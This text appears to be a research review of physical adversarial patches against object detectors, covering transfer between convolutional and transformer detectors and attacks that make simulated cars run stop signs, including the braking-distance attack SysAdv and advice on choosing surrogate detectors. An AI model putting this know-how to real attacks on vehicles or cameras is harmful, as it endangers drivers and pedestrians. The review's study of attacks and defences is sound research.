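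AdvAD, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), optimises a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and adjusts the weight given to each detector at every step. The update rule shifts weight away from the detector with the larger loss. If the weights start at 0.5 each, the losses are 0.6 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1, the new weights are 0.44 and 0.48, or 48% and 52% after rescaling. This keeps a detector that is hard to fool from dominating the optimisation, but it also directs effort away from the detector that the patch has not yet fooled.

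Zhu and colleagues describe the patch as effective on unseen detectors, but only one of the three detectors in their main test was unseen: SSD, an older single-pass model. They optimised the patch on the other two. In a separate comparison, they optimised patches on other pairs of detectors, including one that left out Faster R-CNN. The table compares mean AP on COCO for patches tested on the detector left out of their optimisation with mean AP for a patch made on YOLOv5 alone using the method of Thys and colleagues.

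| Unseen detector | White patch | YOLOv5 only | Two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 52.1% | 37.5% | 32.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6% | 33.6% | 33.9% |

The second detector helped by about 5 points on SSD and not at all on Faster R-CNN. The new weighting rule contributed almost nothing to the gain on SSD, since mean AP was 32.2% without it. These results are digital; Zhu and colleagues also photographed printed patches in several places, but they give only example pictures and no success rates.

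These experiments show that optimising a patch on several detectors can improve transfer, but not that it does so reliably. They used only two or three detectors, and a larger set may help more.

### Stronger patches from a single detector

Other methods keep one surrogate detector and try to stop the patch from depending too heavily on it. Cheng and colleagues argue that in an ordinary patch every part relies on the others, so damage to one area can disable the whole patch. Their method, DePatch, divides the patch into a grid and makes 20% to 50% of the blocks transparent at random during optimisation, so the remaining blocks have to work without them. The grid starts with four large blocks and moves to 36 small ones. DePatch also shifts the grid so that no fixed group of pixels always stays together.

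DePatch was meant to help with hands and shadows that cover part of the patch, but it also improved transfer. Cheng and colleagues optimised a patch on YOLOv2 and compared it with AdvTexture, an older clothing pattern also optimised on YOLOv2. They ran digital tests on three detectors not used in the optimisation, where AP without a patch is close to 100%. With AdvTexture, AP was 88% on YOLOv3, 91% on YOLOv5 and 76% on Faster R-CNN. With DePatch, it was 32%, 60% and 55%. They tested a noise patch only on YOLOv2, where AP was 96%.

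Changing the surrogate had an even larger effect on some targets. When Cheng and colleagues optimised DePatch on Faster R-CNN, AP fell to 26% on YOLOv3 and 39% on YOLOv5, lower than with the patch optimised on YOLOv2. But Wu and colleagues had found that patches from Faster R-CNN transferred poorly to YOLO models, so neither kind of detector is always the better surrogate.

TriPatch, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, also optimises on one detector at a time, but attacks three parts of the detector's output. It lowers the "person" scores, pushes the boxes away from the real person, and spreads the strongest boxes apart to interfere with non-maximum suppression. The idea is that the other parts can compensate if the patch attacks only one.

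The reported transfer is strong. On INRIA images, patches from seven other detectors reduced YOLOv8's mean AP to between 12% and 21%, and patches from YOLO models reduced Faster R-CNN's to between 32% and 44%. These figures follow the paper's text, but the table's headings conflict with it about which detectors produced the patches and which were tested. If the headings are right, the 32% to 44% range is for patches made on Faster R-CNN and tested on YOLO models, which would make Faster R-CNN a poor surrogate rather than a difficult target.

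The experiment also had no plain or random patch as a control. Two of TriPatch's three losses shift bounding boxes, so the patch might lower mean AP without hiding many people. Its printed patches worked at close range, but the description of those trials omits which detector was used, so the trials are not evidence of transfer.

### How far transfer has improved

The best comparison of old and new patches comes from Cao and colleagues, who tested them on the same images and included a random patch. They measured the share of images in which at least one person has no box touching them, which avoids the problem with displaced boxes. The table averages results over eight collections of photographs, seven of them taken from cars. All the optimised patches were optimised on YOLOv2, so the other five detectors are unseen. P³A, the team's own method, lowers a box's score and its overlap with the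 person together. It also shrinks people relative to the image during optimisation, because pedestrians appear small in photographs taken from cars.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.4% | 17.0% | 18.2% | 22.1% | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| Thys and colleagues | 21.9% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 31.6% | 22.2% |
| DePatch | 35.1% | 39.9% | 22.4% | 31.1% | 34.9% | 25.7% |
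| T-SEA | 67.2% | 36.2% | 23.2% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 35.2% |
| P³A | 71.3% | 50.2% | 31.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% | 49.5% |

With the random patch's rate subtracted, the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues gained only 5 points on average across the five unseen detectors. DePatch and T-SEA each gained about 11, and P³A gained 23. P³A improved on the earlier patches, but it gained 55 points on YOLOv2 itself, so it lost more than half of its effect on the unseen detectors. Part of its lead comes from handling small pedestrians better, not from better transfer.

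A better surrogate would have raised these figures. When Cao and colleagues optimised P³A on SSD instead of YOLOv2, its success rate rose from 47.5% to 62.8% on Faster R-CNN and from 35.7% to 48.7% on YOLOv5. SSD is an old model, so the advantage of large, recent surrogates in the 28-detector test does not hold everywhere. An attacker without access to the target could optimise patches on several surrogates, test them on known detectors and keep the one that transfers best.

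There is much less evidence for printed patches. Wu and colleagues photographed people holding posters at 15 locations. Their YOLOv2 poster fooled FCOS, an anchor-free detector not used to optimise it, while the baseline posters did not. But the version of Faster R-CNN they tested was only slightly affected. When they printed the patterns on sweatshirts, about half the attacks on YOLOv2 succeeded and few transferred. FCOS was quite robust to the clothes, although it had been the detector most vulnerable to the posters.

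Cao and colleagues filmed a standing pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h. With the P³A patch printed on A4 paper, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for 2.3 consecutive seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds or less for three older patches. With a blank sheet, it detected the person reliably. The paper does not say which detector they optimised the printed patch on. If it was a different convolutional detector, this would be the strongest physical evidence of transfer between such detectors.

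## Patches against transformer detectors

Nearly all the detectors in these transfer tests were convolutional. Transformer detectors, which descend from DETR (2020), find objects differently. An attacker who can inspect a transformer detector may be able to optimise a patch on it directly, but one who can't may have to rely on a patch optimised on a YOLO model, which may not transfer. A detector could be vulnerable to the direct attack and still resist every patch from a convolutional surrogate, so the two attacks need to be tested separately.

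### From image features to object queries

DETR starts with a convolutional network, its backbone, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors called tokens. With the usual ResNet-50 backbone, neighbouring tokens are 32 pixels apart, so a 416 × 416 image gives 13 × 13 = 169 tokens, the same grid as in YOLOv2.

The tokens then pass through the encoder, which updates each one using all the others. This step is called self-attention. For every token, the network computes three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The better the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, the more weight token $j$ gets in the new version of token $i$:

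$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\big)},\qquad z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights $a_{ij}$ for each token add to 1, so $z_i$ is a weighted average of values from the whole image.

The decoder then uses a fixed number of object queries, 100 in the original DETR. These are vectors learned during training that can each become one detection. In every decoder layer, the object queries first exchange information through self-attention. They then draw information from the image through cross-attention, which uses the same formula but takes queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. After the last layer, a small network converts each object query into a class and a box. Most are classified as "no object".

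DETR needs no non-maximum suppression because its training teaches it to report each object only once. For each training image, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one of DETR's 100 predictions, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error. If the image shows three people, three predictions should be people and the other 97 should be "no object". A patch on a person should therefore usually have to suppress only one strong detection in DETR, whereas in a YOLO model it would have to suppress many overlapping ones.

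Later models change parts of this design. Deformable DETR computes attention over a few sampled positions instead of all tokens. DINO adds a training task in which the network corrects noisy boxes. RT-DETR is a faster version for real-time use. YOLOS, despite its name, is a transformer with no convolutional backbone.

### Two opposite expectations

Attention might dilute a patch, because each token draws on the whole image and the patch is only a small part of it. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) says that attention across the whole image gives some resilience to pixel-level noise. Attention could instead give a patch a direct route to every part of the image, so that one patch can disturb everything.

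The attention formula allows a patch to have either little influence or a great deal. If all 169 tokens match a given query equally well, with a score of 0 before the exponential, each gets a weight of 1/169, or 0.6%, and a patch that covers four tokens contributes only 2.4% of the result. But if a single patch token reaches a score of 5 while the others stay at 0, its weight rises to 47%, and at a score of 8 it is 95%. An optimised pattern might therefore dominate the result where an ordinary object would have little influence, provided that the attacker can find a pattern with such high scores.

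Convolutional detectors also use spatial context. Saha and colleagues showed with their contextual patch that each prediction of a YOLO model depends on a large part of the image. But attention can give a distant token a large weight in a single step.

### Attacks optimised on transformer detectors

In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues optimised patches to take over DETR's attention by making the patch's keys match other tokens' queries. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, describe the result as a huge loss of performance. They add that the study did not test other versions of DETR or measure transfer, which limits what it shows about transformer detectors in general.

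In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that attracting attention from the whole image is inefficient because objects and background have very different features, and a single patch can hardly match both. In DETR, attention also tends to weaken with distance and to be strongest between tokens of the same object. Their method, LQA, therefore raises attention only between the patch and the object it sits on.

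LQA also attacks the decoder. In each layer, the decoder adds the result of cross-attention to a copy of the object query from before that step. The team found that in later layers the sum increasingly resembles this copy, so new information from the image, including the patch, has less effect. LQA lowers the copy's share of the sum to give the patch more influence.

The team optimised every patch on the original DETR and tested it on five other transformer detectors, so the results show transfer within the transformer family. Each patch was 13% as tall as the person's box, which is about 4% of the area of a box 2.5 times as tall as it is wide. The patches in the 28-detector test by Bayer, Münch and colleagues covered 22%. The table gives the loss in AP for people on the INRIA photographs, in percentage points. The basic patch only raises the "background" score, while Patch-Fool, an earlier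 method, raises attention between the patch and the whole image.

| Target | AP without patch | Basic patch | Patch-Fool | LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor DETR | 80.9% | 32.7 | 33.8 | 64.4 |
| DAB-DETR | 79.8% | 26.4 | 33.9 | 60.4 |
| Conditional DETR | 75.0% | 38.3 | 56.3 | 68.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.2% | 36.5 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| DINO | 85.0% | 16.7 | 12.5 | 38.5 |

LQA lowered AP by 57.7 points on average, compared with 30.1 for the basic patch. Most of the gain came from the attack on the encoder. LQA lowered AP by 52.0 points without its decoder part, but by only 34.4 without its encoder part. On COCO photographs, LQA lowered AP by 31 to 48 points. The paper reports an average of 33.8 for these photographs, but its five results average 39.2.

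These results show that small patches can still harm detectors that use attention. LQA did much better than Patch-Fool by concentrating on one object, which is some evidence against the idea that a patch does most damage by disturbing the whole image. But the test favoured LQA because each patch sat in the middle of its target, where it gained little from also affecting more distant objects. It remains unclear whether attention makes contextual patches stronger.

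Wang, Li and colleagues also tested the patch against Anchor DETR and Deformable DETR by showing it on a tablet and filming it with a phone. They consider the attack viable in practice but give no success rate. They observed that lighting, viewing angle and the display medium significantly affected the attack.

An attacker may be able to optimise a patch against a transformer detector without access to its internals. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* describes PatchBandit, an attack that needs only the detector's scores. It tries small random changes to the patch and adjusts the patch towards those that lower the score. It also searches for a good position and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. An attack counts as successful if it lowers the confidence of the image's top class by at least 0.25 and brings it to 0.10 or less. The table gives the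 success rates in digital tests.

| Patch size | YOLOS | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as needed | 59.1% | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| Fixed, 3.7% of the image | 36.0% | 48.2% | 66.2% |
| Fixed, 14.8% of the image | 55.4% | 71.1% | 79.6% |

The transformer was harder to fool at every size, but the attack still worked on more than half the images. YOLOS has no convolutional backbone, so such a backbone can't explain its vulnerability. The comparison covers only one model of each kind and has no plain patch as a control, so some of the successes may come from the patch covering the object. It also can't show which detector took the most effort to fool, because the paper gives conflicting query counts. For YOLOv5, for example, the median is 1,079 in one table and 49 in another.

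PatchBandit makes a new patch for each image, which suits an attacker who can feed pictures to the detector and read its scores. Someone who wants to walk past a camera undetected needs one patch that works across many images. The team printed one of its patches but tested it only on YOLOv5.

DINO can also be attacked directly. In Hingun and colleagues' road-sign test, the largest patches fooled it about as often as they fooled the two convolutional detectors. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) extends an attack on the encoder's attention from DETR to DINO, although it reports that the two compute attention differently.

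Attacks aimed at transformers can be as fragile as others. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced AFOG, an attack designed specifically for transformer detectors. When Winter and colleagues tried it on DETR with changes spread over the whole image, mean AP fell from 80.3% to 13.2%. Resizing the altered images to their original dimensions raised it back to 66.6%, and a camera system might resize images before detection anyway.

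### Patches from YOLO models

The main evidence on transfer from convolutional detectors comes from AdvSerial, the clothing pattern by Huang and colleagues. They optimised versions of it on YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, then tested each version on the other detectors. The table gives the range of attack success rates, where success means the detector failed to find the person.

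| Optimised on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.2–61.9% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.1–74.7% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.8–29.9% |

Some YOLO patterns clearly transfer to Deformable DETR, because the top rate of 62% is much too high to be likely if the patterns were only covering part of each person. A rate of 16%, at the lower end, may mean little, because plain and random patterns hid about as many people from YOLOv2 and there is no such control for Deformable DETR.

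The YOLO patterns also worked better on Deformable DETR than on Faster R-CNN, which is convolutional. If attention made transformers resistant to these patterns, one would expect the opposite. But the Faster R-CNN figures are uncertain because the paper's results for that detector conflict.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the features each family of detectors relies on, and to their detection heads and training objectives. Alternatively, the YOLO models may be easier to fool. The comparison changes both the surrogate and the target, so it can't show which explanation is right. A fairer test would compare several patterns on the same target. On YOLOv2, for instance, the pattern from YOLOv5 reached 87%, so the one from Deformable DETR was good but not the best.

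Model size probably doesn't explain everything. YOLOv2 and the small version of YOLOv5 need less than a tenth as much computation per image as Deformable DETR, which might make them easier targets. But YOLOv3 needs almost twice as much as Deformable DETR, and the pattern worked equally well on it. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525, which suggests that the three YOLO results differ by no more than three images. Such close agreement between three quite different detectors is surprising and is a reason to repeat the experiment.

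If the result holds, an attacker who doesn't know the target's design would do better to optimise a patch on Deformable DETR than on a YOLO model. LQA's results support the same conclusion for transformer targets. A company that replaces YOLO with a transformer may be safer from old YOLO patches, but attackers can download transformer detectors and use them as surrogates.

Huang and colleagues filmed a person walking in clothing printed with an adversarial pattern, 5 to 30 metres from a camera mounted 5 metres above the ground. Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN were more reliable than the YOLO models at close range but became worse at medium to long distances. It is unclear from the description which version of the pattern each detector faced, so this could have been a direct attack or transfer.

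### RT-DETR and open-vocabulary detectors

In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of transformers. They rebuilt real street scenes in 3D, added animated pedestrians, and optimised a clothing pattern on YOLOv5 as the pedestrians moved through the scenes. They then tested this pattern and patterns from earlier methods on other detectors. One was Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects that match a written description instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The table gives attack success rates for three of the patterns.

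| Target | AdvReal | T-SEA | MotionPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 26.2% | 49.9% | 79.3% |
| YOLO26 | 30.9% | 47.4% | 80.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.3% | 39.3% | 65.2% |
| DETR | 13.2% | 39.1% | 63.9% |
| RT-DETR | 4.9% | 13.5% | 36.5% |
| Grounding DINO | 8.5% | 19.2% | 39.8% |

DETR was about as vulnerable as Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector closely related to Faster R-CNN. RT-DETR was much harder to fool, whichever pattern the pedestrian wore, a difference that treating transformer detectors as one group would hide. Like DETR, RT-DETR has a convolutional backbone, so such a backbone doesn't by itself make a transformer detector an easy target for YOLO patches.

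The paper also gives transfer figures for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, but these are unreliable. MotionPatch's transfer figures for the two detectors, 69.0% and 79.9% respectively, are identical to its direct-attack figures. Two such matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the direct results may have ended up in the transfer table by mistake.

Three larger vision-language models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, missed the person in 19% to 29% of cases with MotionPatch. The paper gives no rates for plain clothing, but the AdvReal pattern is a rough substitute because RT-DETR missed only 4.9% of the pedestrians who wore it. If the two patterns covered similar areas, most of MotionPatch's 36.5% comes from the pattern itself.

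An attack that succeeds on a third of views could still matter if the detector's failures are consecutive, but these averages don't show whether they are. In Yuan and Zhang's tests, patches worked over different ranges of camera positions on RT-DETR and YOLOv8. Wang, Long and colleagues also filmed people in printed clothing, but ran only YOLOv5 on those videos, so their evidence of transfer to transformers comes entirely from simulation.

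### DINO's resistance and its backbone

The best-known evidence that attacks fail on transformers comes from a benchmark by Winter and colleagues, which excluded patches and tested digital changes spread over the whole image. They generated these changes using convolutional detectors and a version of Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone, and concluded that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. The table shows the percentage of its clean mean AP that each detector lost under OSFD, the strongest attack in the benchmark.

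| Target | Backbone | From YOLOv3 | From Faster R-CNN | From Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% (direct) |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

DINO resisted these attacks, but DETR, also a transformer detector, lost about 90% of its mean AP under each one. Its results were almost identical to those of FCOS, a convolutional detector with the same ResNet-50 backbone. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that a DETR-type encoder and decoder protect a detector.

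DINO's backbone may explain part of its resistance. The attack that hurt it most came from Mask R-CNN, the only surrogate with a Swin backbone. In the LQA experiments, DINO was again the only target with a Swin backbone, while the other four had ResNet-50. On INRIA, it lost the least AP under all six methods compared.

But a Swin backbone can't be the full explanation either. Mask R-CNN has one and still lost 78% to 86% of its mean AP to OSFD changes made using the two convolutional surrogates. Its Swin-T is much smaller than DINO's Swin-L, so size may matter. The rest of DINO's design and its training may also contribute. Against CAA and EBAD, two attacks in the benchmark that aim to make a detector mislabel objects, newer models did better whatever their type. With both attacks at the same nominal strength, the convolutional YOLOX lost 11% to 12%, while DETR lost 47% to 55%.

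A patch might also behave differently from these attacks. It changes a small area with no limit on strength, whereas the benchmark's attacks make limited changes across the whole image. Most of them also compute a new change for each image, which gives them an advantage over a single printed patch. DINO's resistance to these attacks is reason to expect some resistance to transferred patches, but doesn't show how much.

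Nazeri and colleagues studied transfer in the other direction, from DETR to Faster R-CNN, also with changes to the whole image. They measured transfer as the drop in the target's AP divided by the drop in the surrogate's, so a 30-point drop on DETR and a 15-point drop on Faster R-CNN would count as 50% transfer. On COCO, transfer was 51% to 71% for three standard attacks, but only 43.5% for an attack the team designed for DETR. After they retrained all the models on KITTI, a driving dataset, transfer for the standard attacks was 72% to 106%.

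The paper calls transfer to Faster R-CNN limited because attacks usually transferred better between versions of DETR. Still, the standard attacks kept more than half their effect when the detector design changed completely. All the models had ResNet backbones, which may have helped the attacks transfer.

### Large differences within one architecture

Cools and colleagues trained four vision transformers built on the ViT-B/16 design to decide whether an image showed a person. When images of people included a patch, the four models missed the person in 40.0%, 65.2%, 66.4% and 99.97% of them. These models are image classifiers, so the results don't show whether a detector would miss a person.

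The paper's method section describes optimising a patch for each classifier separately, so the technique for making patches seems to have carried over from convolutional networks to transformers, not a finished patch. The paper nevertheless presents its result as evidence that patches themselves transfer. The patches were also 30% to 60% of the image size, and the team had no random patch for comparison, so some of the errors may come from the patch hiding the person.

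Two of the four classifiers differed mainly in their earlier training, and the one trained on the larger image collection was harder to fool (40.0% compared with 66.4%). The most vulnerable classifier, also called DINO, is a different model from the detector of that name. Models with the same basic architecture can differ by 60 points, so a comparison between one transformer detector and one convolutional detector is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

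Labarbarie and colleagues' later patch also targets classifiers. It shifts a model's features using optimal transport, a way to measure the distance between two distributions. Targeting features could help such a patch transfer between architectures. But a detector also has to locate the object, and with DETR the attack's effect would also have to persist through the object queries.

### An experiment that could settle the question

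The existing comparisons change the backbone, the rest of the detector, the model size and the training all at once. Researchers could separate the effect of the backbone from that of the rest of the detector by building a Faster R-CNN and a DETR-type detector, each in one version with a ResNet backbone and one with a Swin backbone of similar size. They would need to train all four detectors on the same images, several times each, because differences between training runs could otherwise be mistaken for differences between designs.

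Researchers would then optimise a patch on each detector and test it on all the others, with a plain patch of the same size as a control. Score thresholds differ between detectors, so they should set each detector's threshold so that all of them find the same share of people when there is no patch. Counting missed people would be better than measuring AP, which also falls when the patch creates false boxes.

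If patches from the ResNet version of Faster R-CNN fool the ResNet version of DETR but fail on both Swin versions, the backbone determines whether they transfer. If they fail on both DETR-type detectors but work on both versions of Faster R-CNN, the protection comes from the attention and object queries. Neither part of the architecture would be a reliable defence if the results varied more between training runs than between designs.

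The test would have to include printed patches, filmed from several distances and angles. Existing photographs can't replace them. Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues compared YOLO11 and RT-DETR on the APRICOT photographs in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, but APRICOT dates from 2019, before either detector existed, so none of its patches was optimised on them. A detector that resists these patches may still be fooled by one optimised on it.

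The researchers should also include a patch optimised jointly on a convolutional detector and a transformer. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of detector is in use would probably try this, and a transformer that resists patches optimised on YOLO alone might not resist a jointly optimised one.

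## Stop-sign attacks in a simulated driving system

Most of the experiments so far counted the frames in which a detector missed an object. But a car can miss a stop sign in some frames and still stop, as long as it detects the sign often enough and early enough to brake in time. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks would make a simulated car drive past the stop line. None did, although the attacked detectors missed the sign in about 45% of frames on average. The team then designed an attack around the car's braking distance, which made the car run the stop sign in most trials.

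### From detection to braking

In the simulated car, the detector looks for the sign in each camera frame and passes its results to a tracker, which links detections of the same object over time. A planner uses the tracked objects to decide where the car should go and whether it should stop. A controller then operates the brakes, throttle and steering.

The tracker makes the car much less sensitive to single detection errors. With settings from Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, it starts a track once the detector has found the sign in four frames in a row and deletes the track only after six misses in a row. Until then, it estimates where the sign should be, so the system does not lose a sign that the detector has just missed.

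The planner must know about the sign before the car reaches its minimum braking distance,

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 15 metres. At 25 mph it needs about 10 metres, and at 35 mph about 20. A patch that starts to work only when the car is closer than this has almost no effect on whether it stops in time.

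### Filmed signs and a simulated car

The team chose the attacks with the best published results against four detectors. They used the RP2 stickers from the 2018 stop-sign experiments against YOLOv2, and two later methods, SIB and FTE, against YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They rebuilt RP2 and FTE because no code was available. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames under the original test conditions, close to the 63.5% that Eykholt and colleagues reported. For SIB, they printed sign images that its inventors supplied.

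A simulator may not reproduce how a printed pattern looks to a camera, so the team put full-size signs beside a road and filmed them with a phone along a car's path, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range, using at least 400 frames every time.

They then fed these rates into the driving simulator. The simulator has the sign's exact position, so it can supply a perfect detection in every frame. If the real detector had missed the sign in 60% of the frames filmed at some distance, the team's software randomly discarded 60% of the simulated detections at that distance. The tracker, planner and controller received only the remaining detections. The car made ten runs for each combination of attack, detector and speed, from slightly different starting positions.

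### Missed frames without missed stops

The attack success rate, the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, ranged from 5.2% for SIB on Faster R-CNN to 71.2% for RP2 on YOLOv2. The paper reports no violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph. However, a later table omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because it includes only cases in which the car always stopped at a clean sign. We can therefore conclude little about the attacks from those three cases.

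*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the fact that misdetection exceeded 70% without affecting the car as a reason to test on real hardware. But the 71.2% figure overstates how well the attack worked, because it averages the nine ranges equally and YOLOv2 could not detect even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away.

| Distance | Clean sign missed | RP2 sign missed |
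|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–45 m | 100% | 99.9–100% |

A clean sign scores 66.4% by the same measure, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points. From 10 to 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the sign with stickers slightly more often than the clean one. In this case, the attack failed to stop the car from detecting the sign largely because it had little effect on the detector at the distances that mattered.

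The SIB attack on YOLOv3 shows how the tracker and the braking distance protect the car. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames, compared with 100% for a clean one. If frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in four given frames is $0.096^4$, or about 1 in 12,000. Under Apollo's settings, the tracker deletes an existing track only after six misses in a row, and the chance of that in any given six frames is about 1 in 1.3 million.

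An attack is more likely to succeed if it prevents the tracker from starting a track before the car reaches this stretch. At 30 mph, a camera that takes 20 frames per second records about seven frames between 20 and 15 metres. There is about an 86% chance that these include four detections in a row, so the car would still usually notice the sign in time. A patch has to hide the sign in nearly every frame just before the car must brake to cause violations reliably.

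### An attack designed around braking distance

Earlier attacks treated every apparent size of the sign within a chosen range as equally important. But the sign's apparent size doubles between 40 and 20 metres and doubles again between 20 and 10, while a car at constant speed records twice as many frames over the first stretch as over the second. The sign therefore looks small in most frames. It looks largest inside the braking distance, when the car can no longer stop in time.

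The team's method, SysAdv, accounts for both facts. It focuses on the distances between the point where the detector can first detect the sign and the point where the car must brake, and it weights each apparent size of the sign by how often the camera will record it. It can be added to existing attacks. The team printed the new signs, filmed them and ran the simulation again. The table compares how often the detector missed the sign in the last five metres before the braking point with how often the car ran the stop sign.

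| Attack and detector | Speed | Missed just before braking, original | With SysAdv | Violations, original | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 23.8% | 88.0% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 34.7% | 0% | 40% |
| | 30 mph | 12.7% | 94.0% | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 42.1% | 0% | 10% |
| | 30 mph | 0.3% | 47.2% | 0% | 80% |
| | 35 mph | 11.8% | 93.4% | 0% | 100% |

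Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The attack success rate over all distances rose much less; on YOLOv5, for example, it went from 41.0% to 62.3%. Two attacks with fairly similar overall success rates can therefore affect the car very differently. Choosing the right distances without the new weights raised violations to 28% on average, and using the new weights alone raised them to 20%.

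Slower cars were safer. At 25 mph, the car can wait to brake until it is about 10 metres from the sign, where the patches worked less well. SysAdv at first caused no violations on YOLOv5 at that speed. The 10% in the table comes from a version with an added smoothness term.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulator discarded each detection independently, but real misses tend to come in runs. Suppose the detector missed the sign throughout the stretch from 20 to 15 metres on 9.6% of approaches and detected it in every frame on the others. The miss rate in the footage would be the same, but the chance of four misses in a row would be almost 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 12,000. Assuming independence may therefore make a weak attack look weaker than it is.

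It can also make a strong attack look stronger. With SysAdv on YOLOv3, the detector found the sign in 6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If those detections are independent, four in a row are extremely unlikely. If they cluster on the same approaches, the tracker might start a track in up to 6% of cases.

The lack of violations also depends on how hard the car can brake. In a further test at 35 mph, the team reduced the deceleration from 6 to 3.4 metres per second squared, which increases the braking distance from about 20 to 36 metres. With this gentler braking, the car committed violations under the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. It committed none with hard braking under either setting. The paper gives no figures for a clean sign under gentle braking, so the attack may not have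 caused all of the violations. SysAdv caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs under both settings and both levels of braking.

Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. An attack that made the car run the sign 20% of the time would still produce no violations in about one of every nine sets of ten runs.

The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the car also doesn't extend to pedestrians. When the team tested an older adversarial T-shirt in the same way, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, compared with 82% for SysAdv. The paper gives no collision rate for ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions might have happened even without the pattern.

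All the tests used the same basic tracking method, planner and simulator, and SysAdv requires full access to the detector. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, warns that simplified test systems may misrepresent how well attacks work, because real systems switch between algorithms and tolerate small errors. Some production cars also store the signs they detect. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) predicts that this will reduce an attack's effect even if the attacker can inspect the detector.

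### Later tests with stop signs

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested SysAdv again while developing a defence. They attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres. An undefended YOLO detector detected the sign as usual until the car was 12 metres away. It then missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. In the 2023 tests, SysAdv had worked best at long range. Wu and colleagues explain that their patch did not work beyond 12 metres because the camera could not capture enough of the pattern.

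By the braking-distance argument, this printed patch works too late. A car travelling at 40 km/h (about 25 mph) needs roughly 10 metres to stop. At 20 frames per second, its camera would record about 14 frames between 20 and 12 metres from the sign, and the patch would have no effect in any of them.

Yet without a defence, the same team's simulated car often failed to stop at a patched sign, even though it needed to detect the sign in only three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. It always stopped at a clean sign. With the patch, it missed more stops as its speed rose from 20 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half its stops even after the team partly matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack. The simulated patch seems to have worked from further away than the printed one, so the road test doesn't confirm the simulated failures.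 The defence, which keeps changing the detector's parameters, almost eliminated missed stops.

Older attacks can also succeed in a different simulated car. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car in the CARLA simulator stopped correctly at a clean sign but drove past signs altered with earlier methods, including those of Chen and Eykholt. The detector found the altered signs too late for the automatic brakes to stop the car. An attack therefore doesn't have to hide a sign completely if the car has little distance left in which to stop.

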